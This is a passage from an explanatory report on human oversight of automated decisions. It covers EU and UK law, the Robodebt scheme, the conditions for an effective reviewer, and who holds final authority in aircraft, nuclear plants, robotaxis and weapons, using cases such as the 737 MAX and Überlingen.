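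The Commission's summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. The experiment's result supports this for reviewers who receive only a warning. But preventing discrimination was not part of the participants' task, and they were paid for picking good performers. The experiment therefore does not show what reviewers would do if they were instructed to make fair decisions and paid for doing so.

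Interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment suggest why incentives matter. The volunteers saw their role as representing their employer's point of view, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Thirteen people are too few to show how common this deference is, but it is unsurprising among employees whose job is to hire or lend on a company's behalf.

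The experiment also shows why a reviewer can miss discrimination in her own work. In any one pair of candidates, she might prefer the man because he interviewed better. The researchers detected the bias by comparing almost 17,000 choices statistically.

### What European and British law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises, subject to safeguards. A common safeguard is the right to have a person review the decision.

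An organisation can technically avoid a law that restricts only "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "approve". *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws and official documents and found that 20 restricted only decisions made without human involvement. European regulators have responded to this loophole by saying that human involvement must be more than a token gesture.

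The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Having an employee at the end of the process therefore does not necessarily exempt it from Article 22. By the same reasoning, a job seeker's profile that advisers change in fewer than 1 in 100 cases could well count as an automated decision.

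The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, regulates oversight more directly. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Member states can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

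Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An amending law of 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting prEN 18229-1, a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. If the European Commission formally adopts such a standard as a reference, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

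Article 14 of the EU AI Act provides for people to override an output "in any particular situation", meaning case by case. The duty to suspend in Article 26 is closer to a review of the rule itself. But neither would necessarily have applied to Robodebt, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. Regardless of the damage it did, dividing a salary by 26 would probably not count as artificial intelligence.

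By contrast, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now allows most significant decisions to be fully automated, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act counts a decision as fully automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", so having someone approve it without real review should not be enough to avoid these duties.

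Under this approach, the review often comes after the decision, and only if someone asks for it. Green objects to rights to request a review because they put the burden on people who have already been harmed and may not know they can complain. In the Robodebt pilots, most people did not respond, which suggests that relying on requests could exclude many of those who most need a review.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

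Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make flawed systems more acceptable without making them safer. His argument has four premises:

1. Governments and courts permit doubtful algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. People cannot reliably provide the protection that these policies promise.
3. The algorithms therefore go on doing much the same harm.
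4. The promise of oversight nonetheless reduces scrutiny and shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

For the first premise, Green cites the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Loomis*. In 2016 the court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score must change some sentences to improve sentencing and is useless otherwise. The court has a partial answer, since a score could prompt a judge to look again at a few cases without deciding any of them, but the court had no evidence that judges use scores this way.

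The second premise is based on studies of people working with algorithms. In London, police officers judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. In several US jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, find the evidence mixed and cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors. Green himself mentions one, a child welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many mistaken scores. The Swedish breast-screening trial is another reason to doubt that oversight always fails. The second premise is therefore too strong as a general claim, but it is a sensible starting assumption for an agency that has not tested its reviewers.

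If the second premise holds for a given system, the third follows for errors in individual cases. The third also holds for unlawful or unfair rules, even when reviewers are excellent, as Robodebt's arithmetic shows. Green similarly argues that even a perfect reviewer of a surveillance system would only make the surveillance more accurate, and critics would find it harder to argue that the police should not use the system.

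Vivid examples support the fourth premise, but they cannot show that oversight rules lead governments to adopt more bad systems than they otherwise would. In one example, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Australia adopted Robodebt while deliberately removing people from the process, so a flawed system can win approval without the promise of a human check. But ministers' use of the Ombudsman's report is a clear case of a weak check protecting a bad rule from criticism.

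Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness under the AI Act, includes accountability and empathy among the aspects of fairness it discusses. A claimant benefits from being able to explain herself to an official, even if the official is no more accurate than the machine. This is a good reason to give people someone to talk to, but it does not justify using an algorithm that would otherwise be unacceptable.

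Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than removing the reviewers. An agency would first have to write a report explaining why an algorithm suits the decision and providing experimental evidence that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could use the system. He cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a precedent, because city departments there need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

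Robodebt is a hard test for Green's proposal because it had some institutional oversight. Lawyers commented on it, cabinet approved it and an ombudsman investigated it. However, it lacked publicity at the start. The cabinet proposal concealed the averaging, but welfare organisations identified the problem within months of the full launch. Requiring the government to publish the formula in advance might well have stopped the scheme, so the openness in Green's plan may matter more than the extra layer of approval.

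### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Sterz and her co-authors start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs to achieve it. They arrive at four conditions:

- **Power to intervene.** She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
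- **Access to information.** She knows enough about the system, the risk and the available remedies to choose one. This can include knowledge of law or social norms.
- **Agency.** She can choose a course of action and carry it out. Dull or exhausting work can deprive her of this control over her own attention.
- **Fitting intentions.** She actually wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An organisation cannot fairly blame a reviewer for the outcome if it gives her no real power or information, yet Green accuses agencies of doing this.

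People seem to share this intuition. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a system whose operation ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. Reviewers without a meaningful choice may also stop trying, although the feelings reported here do not prove that.

Polish advisers had formal power over each profile, but many lacked the time and freedom to use it. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could choose for themselves and had been plainly warned about the model, but some of those interviewed put their employer's interests first. Faas and colleagues accept that designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions, but suggest that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. Better work design would probably not be enough where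 the employer wants the unfair result.

The conditions describe one person, but in a large organisation different people may each meet some of them. In 2014, the Social Services lawyers understood the defect and reported it, but they could not stop the scheme. Ministers and department heads could have stopped it but did not. A tribunal hearing an individual claimant's case had both knowledge and power, but its power covered only her debt. The organisation therefore has to connect the people who find a defect with people who can change the rule.

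### Organising the review of a rule

This review should begin before launch. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, attach any legal advice on that point and record whether the Australian Government Solicitor agrees. It also recommends that departments finalise draft advice within three months or document why they have not. These recommendations address the two points where legal warnings were lost, the cabinet proposal of 2015 and the law firm's draft of 2018.

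An ethical review has to establish whom the system's mistakes will harm and whether those people can realistically correct them. The Royal Commission recommends consulting frontline staff and welfare organisations, who would have known that many recipients had no payslips from five years earlier. It also recommends that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

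After launch, someone should sample decisions from the whole caseload and check them against the law itself. The question the reviewer asks matters more than the size of the sample. In early 2017, 76% of people in the online scheme had averaged debts, so a lawyer who drew five of their files at random had less than one chance in 1,000 of seeing no averaged debt (0.24⁵ ≈ 0.0008). She would have found the problem by asking what evidence proved each person's income, but she could have checked thousands of files against the system's formula without finding anything wrong.

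Detecting unequal outcomes requires a large number of decisions. Suppose a rule refuses 10% of men and 13% of women. A reviewer who sees ten cases of each would expect 1 refusal among the men and 1.3 among the women, a difference too small to notice. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the standard 95% confidence level, an organisation needs about 1,800 decisions for each group. It therefore has to monitor decisions centrally and record gender, even if the model that makes the decisions does not use it. A disparity shows the organisation where to look for an explanation, but does not prove discrimination.

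Monitoring should cover the reviewers as well as the machine. Green recommends tracking overrides for racial disparities, and Gaudeul and colleagues propose reviewing them for bias. In their experiment, uncontrolled human choice after a fair model still produced a bias towards Germans.

The organisation should name the people who may suspend a rule, so that someone can act on a review's findings, and specify in advance what obliges them to consider suspension. Triggers could include a tribunal decision rejecting the rule's reasoning, a legal opinion casting doubt on it, or an unexplained difference in outcomes between groups. Pausing debt recovery also delays the collection of genuine debts, but a delay is usually easier to repair than thousands of wrongful demands. A manager whose budget depends on the rule's savings should not decide alone whether to suspend it.

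Staff also need a protected way to raise concerns that their managers would rather not hear. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes public servants who felt silenced when they objected, some of whom left the service. The Royal Commission calls for better feedback channels for frontline staff, a system that brings significant tribunal decisions to senior officials, and a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman. An escalation route would be stronger if it led outside the department and required a written answer by a deadline. The 2014 lawyers put their warning in writing, but nobody had to answer it before the scheme went ahead.

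Australia's government accepted the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations fully or in principle. However, it promised only to consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. In April 2026, an opinion piece in The New Daily criticised the lack of any change on either. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*, is more positive about the wider reforms, judging that they protect individual rights better and hold some untested promise against large-scale harm, but do little about its structural causes.

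## Who has the last word when person and machine disagree

The government lawyers who doubted Robodebt in 2014 could object in writing but could not stop it. A pilot or plant operator who thinks a machine is wrong may be in the same position, with seconds to act instead of years. Her options depend on which powers the designers gave her and whether she can use them in time.

### Four powers

| Power | What the person can do | What happens if she does nothing |
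|---|---|---|
| Approve | Let a proposed action go ahead | The action does not happen |
| Veto | Block a proposed action without choosing another | The action goes ahead |
| Override | Replace or reverse the machine's decision | The machine's decision stands |
| Stop | Halt the whole system | The system keeps running |

Of the four powers, only approval blocks everything if the person holding it falls asleep. The powers also require different knowledge. Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted software changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. A senior engineer can recognize and refuse an unsafe change without knowing how to write a better one. Stopping a system may take even less knowledge, but it requires a safe state to stop in, which a conveyor belt has and an airliner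 in flight does not.

Final authority belongs to whichever side can act last without the other undoing its action. A person could hold all four powers and still lack final authority if the machine can restart by itself.

Formal authority is also useless to a person who cannot tell when to use it. An opinion piece in Military Times recalls the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s that often halted with an obscure error message. Operators could refuse to continue, but nothing on the screen gave them a reason to. The messages rarely meant anything, so operators pressed a key to proceed, sometimes dozens of times a day. Software faults led to six overdoses, three of them fatal. One operator restarted the machine several times without knowing that each restart delivered another overdose.

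Even people with good information may fail to intervene. In an experiment at Volvo that The Straits Times mentions, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. The override and stop powers that the AI Act requires would not have helped them, because a driver with a working brake pedal already has both.

### Limits that pilots can and cannot exceed

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, a computer sits between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail, so it can block a command. Airbus (2023) says it began using digital fly-by-wire on a large scale with the A320 in 1988, and it has since fitted every new airliner with protections that cover the critical limits of flight. In the normal mode, called normal law, pulling the stick all the way back produces the strongest pull-up the computer allows. One limit is 2.5 g, which means the wings may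 lift at most two and a half times the aircraft's weight.

Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft, starting with the 777, have soft limits. According to Airways, a pilot near the edge of safe flight gets warnings and feels resistance in the controls, but can push through them in an emergency. FlightDeckFriend's *Boeing versus Airbus* quotes Boeing's philosophy that "the pilot is the final authority".

Some pilots wanted Airbus to soften its limits. Captain Ron Rogers of the Air Line Pilots Association, who flew the A320, accepted that pulling more than 3.8 g might damage an aircraft but argued that hitting a mountain would damage it more. Aviation Today (1999) reports his argument and the case its supporters cite, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that fell out of control over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled well over 2.5 g to recover, and the aircraft landed.

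The argument for letting pilots exceed Airbus's 2.5 g limit is sound, but it applies to fewer emergencies than it seems to. A wing can lift at most (speed ÷ stalling speed)² times the aircraft's weight. Airliners approach a runway at roughly 1.3 times their stalling speed, which allows about 1.7 g, so a pilot pulling up to avoid a hillside there will run out of lift long before she reaches the limit. The limit matters only above about 1.6 times the stalling speed. On the approach, hard limits help her because she can pull the stick fully back at once without stalling. The China Airlines case can also be read as support for hard limits, since protection against excessive bank might have prevented the dive.

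Hard limits depend on good data. Airbus (2023) explains that certain malfunctions remove the protections in a fixed order, as the aircraft goes from normal law to alternate law, and the pilot then has to keep the limits in mind herself. Air France 447 went into alternate law when it lost its airspeed readings, and the copilot could then raise the nose until the wings stalled, which normal law would have prevented. He therefore gained final authority when he least understood what the aircraft was doing. Airbus says that since 2020 it has made more alerts and protections available in alternate law, which seems a better response to the accident than either side's position in the argument about g limits.

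### The 737 MAX

Boeing's philosophy did not protect the crews of its 737 MAX. A system called MCAS could move the tailplane to lower the nose when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor was off by 21 degrees, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*, and MCAS relied on it alone.

The captain repeatedly overrode MCAS with a switch on his control column, but each time he released the switch, the system moved the nose down again a few seconds later. According to AirInsight, he held the aircraft at around 5,000 feet while the copilot tried to work out what was wrong. The copilot then said that he had control, and within seconds the aircraft went into its final dive, killing all 189 people on board.

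The crew could also have stopped the system with two switches that cut power to the tailplane motor. A different crew had done that on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely. But the accident crew didn't know about that flight, and Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. The Indonesian investigators also criticised the design assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

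The second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killed 157 people (Wagman, 2019, *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*). That crew did cut off the tailplane motor, but by then the tailplane was so far out of position, and the aircraft flying so fast, that they could not move the tailplane back with the hand wheel, their only alternative.

The pilots could override the system and stop it, but they still lost control of the aircraft. The override ended whenever they released the switch, and stopping the system left them to trim the aircraft by hand, which was too hard. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors, acts only once for each event, and cannot move the tailplane further than a pilot can counter with the control column.

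### Überlingen

The collision-avoidance system TCAS exchanges data between two aircraft and instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the pilots still fly the manoeuvre. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 freighter with a crew of two were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

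| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller orders a descent | |
| 36 | TCAS instruction to climb, as the crew starts to descend | TCAS instruction to descend, which the crew follows |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order | |
| 22 | | TCAS instruction to descend faster |
| 13 | | Crew reports its descent, but the controller does not take it in |
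| 8 | TCAS instruction to climb faster | |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS had instructed them to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, though either one would have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed under the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The BFU agrees that the controller's order would have worked if TCAS had not reacted. If both crews had obeyed TCAS at its standard rate of 1,500 feet per minute, starting after five seconds, the aircraft would have been roughly 1,500 feet apart.

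The rules of the time allowed that. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control priority in avoiding collisions. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, and an international procedures document left pilots to use their "best judgement and full authority". According to Albright (2012), US rules already put TCAS first. Albright also describes a close precedent from January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board missed each other by about 35 feet after a trainee controller gave one crew an order that conflicted with TCAS.

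The right to make the final decision is of little use to a person who lacks the information needed to make it. BFU accepts that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but adds that he "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". The Tupolev crew could not see that the Boeing had received the opposite instruction, which the two aircraft's systems shared over a data link. The controller could not see it either. He was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled his telephones and visual conflict alert.

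In November 2003 ICAO gave TCAS instructions precedence over the controller's, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. The BFU recommended that pilots follow the TCAS instruction unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Under this wording, a pilot told to climb could refuse if, for example, climbing would stall the aircraft, but could not descend instead.

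TCAS was poorly designed for cases where pilots did not follow its instructions. It could reverse those instructions, but among other conditions, the difference in altitude first had to exceed 100 feet in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing were descending together, so the difference stayed too small for TCAS to reverse them.

### Protections that act without the operator

Unlike TCAS, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US fighter jets works even when the pilot is unconscious. It compares the jet's predicted path with a digital terrain map and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet before the system recovered it, and his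 instructor believed the student had less than four seconds to live.

The designers gave the system three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Avoiding interference outranks preventing a crash because pilots can switch the system off, and they would if it kept interrupting them. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the engineers chose when the system should act. Test pilots flew at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The system waits until after that point but acts while the jet can still pull up in time. If the jet is still diving by then, the pilot has probably lost consciousness or doesn't know where the ground is.

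According to NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, the test team at first let pilots override the automatic recovery at any time. The team then found that an accidental push in the wrong direction lasting 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet of altitude, so they locked pilots out of roll and yaw but let them pull up harder. Pilots could still switch the recovery off with a paddle at the base of the stick or a push of 19 pounds of force, which allowed deliberate overrides while usually preventing accidental ones.

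The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The company has an interest in a high figure, but an unconscious student's recovery is hard to explain any other way. Lyons and colleagues raise the concern that pilots who count on a rescue may fly more aggressively, but their interviews with 15 test pilots cannot show whether this happens.

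The automatic scram in a nuclear plant also leaves the operator out of the decision. It usually requires signals from more than one independent measurement channel, for example two out of four, so that one bad sensor can neither cause nor prevent a shutdown, a safeguard MCAS lacked. An operator can start a shutdown herself but cannot cancel an automatic one halfway, because the design requires it to finish before she can reset anything.

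Nuclear plants leave some safety functions under the operator's control, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island shows the risk. The reactor shut down and the emergency cooling pumps started, both automatically. The operators then cut back the flow because a misleading indication led them to believe the system held too much water, and much of the core melted. Locking them out of the pump controls would have prevented the meltdown, but in other circumstances pumping in cold water can damage a plant. Shutdown is easier to automate fully because it is nearly always safe.

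### Advice that a vehicle may reject

Robotaxi companies generally give the last word to the vehicle. Waymo describes its remote agents' answers as advice that the driving system can use or reject, and Zoox told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that its vehicles would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Tesla is an exception, since its remote staff can take control and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

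Letting the vehicle reject the agent's instruction makes sense when her information is out of date. If a cyclist appears in front of the vehicle after she tells it to go, its sensors have the newer information. But a vehicle requests help when it cannot answer a question with confidence, so it is badly placed to reject a wrong answer to that question. The vehicle in Austin had this problem when it sent a query about a school bus and acted on the mistaken reply, which it was formally allowed to reject but in practice could not.

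### Who is more likely to be right

In all these systems, somebody decided in advance whose judgement should prevail. Accuracy is the obvious basis for that choice. Suppose a machine and a person each choose between two answers, the machine is wrong 1% of the time and the person 5%, and their errors are independent. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. In 10,000 cases that gives

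- 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 95 cases in which the person is right,
- 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.99 = 495 cases in which the machine is right.

The person is right in 95 of 590 disagreements, or 16%. In five other cases, the person and the machine are both wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, they agree in those cases and nobody notices the error.

If the person always prevails, she corrects 95 errors and introduces 495. On accuracy alone that is worthwhile only if the machine's errors cost more than 495/95 = 5.2 times as much as hers. For a machine error rate *m* and a human error rate *h*, the threshold is

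*h*(1 − *m*) / *m*(1 − *h*).

The threshold is higher when the person and the machine tend to make the same errors. If the person misses 52.5% of the machine's errors, as in the nuclear handbook's high-dependence category, and is still wrong 5% of the time overall, she is right in only about 10% of disagreements. The threshold then rises to 9.4.

The 16% averages two very different kinds of disagreement. Suppose the two answers are "stop" and "go", and a real danger makes stopping necessary once in 1,000 decisions. Ten million decisions then include 10,000 real dangers.

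| Person's answer | Machine's answer | Disagreements | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Go | 494,600 | 95 |
| Go | Stop | 95,400 | 94,905 |

Danger is so rare that most calls to stop are false, whether they come from the person or the machine. When the two disagree about stopping, the one calling for a stop is therefore almost always wrong.

The decision therefore depends on how much worse an accident is than a needless stop. Letting her stop the machine prevents 95 accidents but adds 494,505 needless stops, or about 5,200 per accident prevented. Letting her cancel the machine's stops avoids 94,905 needless stops but causes 495 accidents, one for every 192 stops avoided. If an accident is more than 5,200 times as bad as a needless stop, either of them should be able to stop and neither should be able to cancel the other's stop, as in a reactor shutdown. If it is between 192 and 5,200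 times as bad, the machine should have the last word on both stopping and continuing. Below 192, she should be able to cancel its stops.

Whether the person or the machine should have final authority is too coarse a question, because an operation may need a person who can always stop the machine but never restart it alone.

### When the odds change

These figures assume fixed error rates, which is least realistic in cases the designers did not foresee. Suppose one case in 100 is unforeseen, and in those cases the machine is wrong 60% of the time and the person 20%. The person is then right in 86% of the disagreements over unforeseen cases. Over all 10,000 cases, the person is right in only 142 of 640 disagreements, or 22%, so a single rule for all cases would still favour the machine. But unforeseen cases make up about 9% of disagreements, compared with 1% of all cases, so a disagreement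 is a reason to look more closely if there is time.

Private information can also change which side is more likely to be right. At Überlingen the machines had it. In other cases the person does, and an operator whose technician has just phoned about a stuck valve should prevail over an automatic controller that has no data about the valve. An organisation can allow for this by asking the person who overrides to state what information she has that the machine lacks. "The valve is stuck" is a stronger answer than "it looks wrong to me", although an experienced operator may be unable to explain a correct suspicion.

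An emergency leaves little time to work out whether the person or the machine has the last word. A benefits officer who disagrees with a computer can spend a week on the file, but crews who receive a TCAS instruction have about five seconds to begin the manoeuvre. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand which source takes priority and train crews to follow it. Using one rule, even a slightly inferior one, is safer than using two that conflict. At Überlingen, the two crews obeyed different sources, and each crew's order would have kept it safe if the other crew had obeyed the same source.

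While people investigate a disagreement, the sensible course is the one they can undo. An agency can keep paying a disputed benefit while a second official checks the file. If the payments turn out to be wrong, the agency may not recover all the money, but it is much harder to compensate a tenant who loses her home after a wrongful cut. This principle doesn't help when neither option can be undone, as when a pilot must choose between a climb and a dive.

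### Reasons for human authority other than accuracy

If the machine is more accurate, time is short, and neither the person nor the machine has information the other lacks, human authority needs some other justification.

A judge or minister can legitimately imprison or tax people because a constitution gives her that power and others can remove her from office. A machine holds no such office, but a legislature can authorise an automatic rule, as it does with tax tables, and the rule's legitimacy does not depend on an official repeating the calculation. This argument works well for a formula that citizens can read and vote to change. It is less convincing for a statistical model that even its developers cannot state as a rule, and adding an official who always agrees with the model would not make it more legitimate.

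Someone has to be accountable for a serious decision, and only a person can explain herself to an inquiry, resign or go to prison. That person need not be the operator. Engineers, managers and ministers can also face an inquiry, and they often had more influence over the result. Green argues that requiring a human to make the final decision may even shield them from accountability.

A defendant may want to be judged by a person, who can understand what prison would mean to her, listen to circumstances that no form covers, and show mercy. A wrongly convicted defendant might say she would rather have had the more accurate machine. At the error rates above, insisting on a human judge would mean 500 wrong decisions in 10,000 instead of 100, so 400 more people would be judged wrongly to protect everyone else's dignity. Letting each defendant choose avoids some of this harm, but many who need a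 hearing may never ask for one, as with reviews on request.

The objection from accuracy is strong when a question has a right answer, such as whether a claimant earned more than the limit. It is much weaker in sentencing, where there is no independent record of the correct number of years and "accuracy" often means agreement with past judges. None of the three reasons has much weight in a cockpit, because passengers have no obvious interest in a human choosing to climb if a machine would choose better.

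### Human judgement over weapons

Many people think a person should decide whether to kill, whatever the error rates. US defence Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the setting.

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over restrictions on the use of the company's Claude models. The Pentagon wanted the models available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The government argued that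 a supplier's restrictions could make a model fail during a military operation, and in March it designated the company a supply chain risk.

In August, a judge in California ruled for Anthropic, finding unlawful retaliation. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another law by two votes to one (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

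The dispute resembles the pilots' quarrel with Airbus, although the soldier who would operate the weapon is not involved in this one. In both cases, a supplier builds in a limit because it expects some uses to end badly, and a customer replies that the people responsible for the mission should decide.

### Moral crumple zones and meaningful control

The person at the last step can become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Similarly, the operator of a complex automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. Elish wrote in a 2019 paper, quoted by The Straits Times, that the operator "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities".

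Elish's account does not require anyone to intend this. The operator was the last person to touch the controls, so investigators and prosecutors turn to her first, as they did after the Tempe crash. But the idea should not excuse every operator. Someone who had clear information, enough time and a working control, and failed to use them, deserves some of the blame. Lion Air's pilots lacked clear information because nobody had told them about MCAS.

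In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for deciding whether people really control a system. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and recognises that others may hold her responsible for its effects.

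Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Auto GCAS can meet both while the pilot is unconscious, because it climbs when pilots would want it to and engineers who understand its limits take responsibility for it. MCAS failed the tracking condition on the accident flights because it kept lowering the nose of an aircraft that was in no danger of stalling. The Therac-25 met neither condition very well, even though an operator confirmed every treatment.

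The account can help diagnose a bad arrangement but is less useful for certifying a good one. It doesn't specify how closely a system must follow people's reasons, or whose reasons count when a supplier, a government and a bystander want different things. An engineer would have to settle those questions before testing a braking system against it. The tracing condition requires only that there be a suitable person somewhere in the chain, and it doesn't guarantee that a court will hold that person responsible instead of the operator.

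### The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The UK has tried to settle this by law for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car to drive itself in stated conditions, and a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must be responsible for how each authorised car drives. The person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", generally commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself. The company instead faces regulatory penalties, including fines and the loss of its authorisation, and its managers can be prosecuted for concealing or misstating safety information.

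The user-in-charge keeps the duties unrelated to steering, such as insuring the car, and must stay fit to drive. If a car travels with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for the journey. Under a 2018 law, the insurer first pays people injured by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so victims do not have to prove what went wrong in the software.

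The Act thus moves criminal liability for the driving away from a person who has given up control. When the car prompts the user to take back control, her immunity lasts through a set transition period. After that, the law treats her as the driver again, whether or not she has understood the road ahead. If regulators set the period to suit the average driver, people like the consistently slow ones in the British simulator trials will become liable again before they are in control of the car.

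The immunity is also limited to users-in-charge of authorised vehicles, so the Act would not protect an employee who supervises a prototype on a public road, as the operator in Tempe did.
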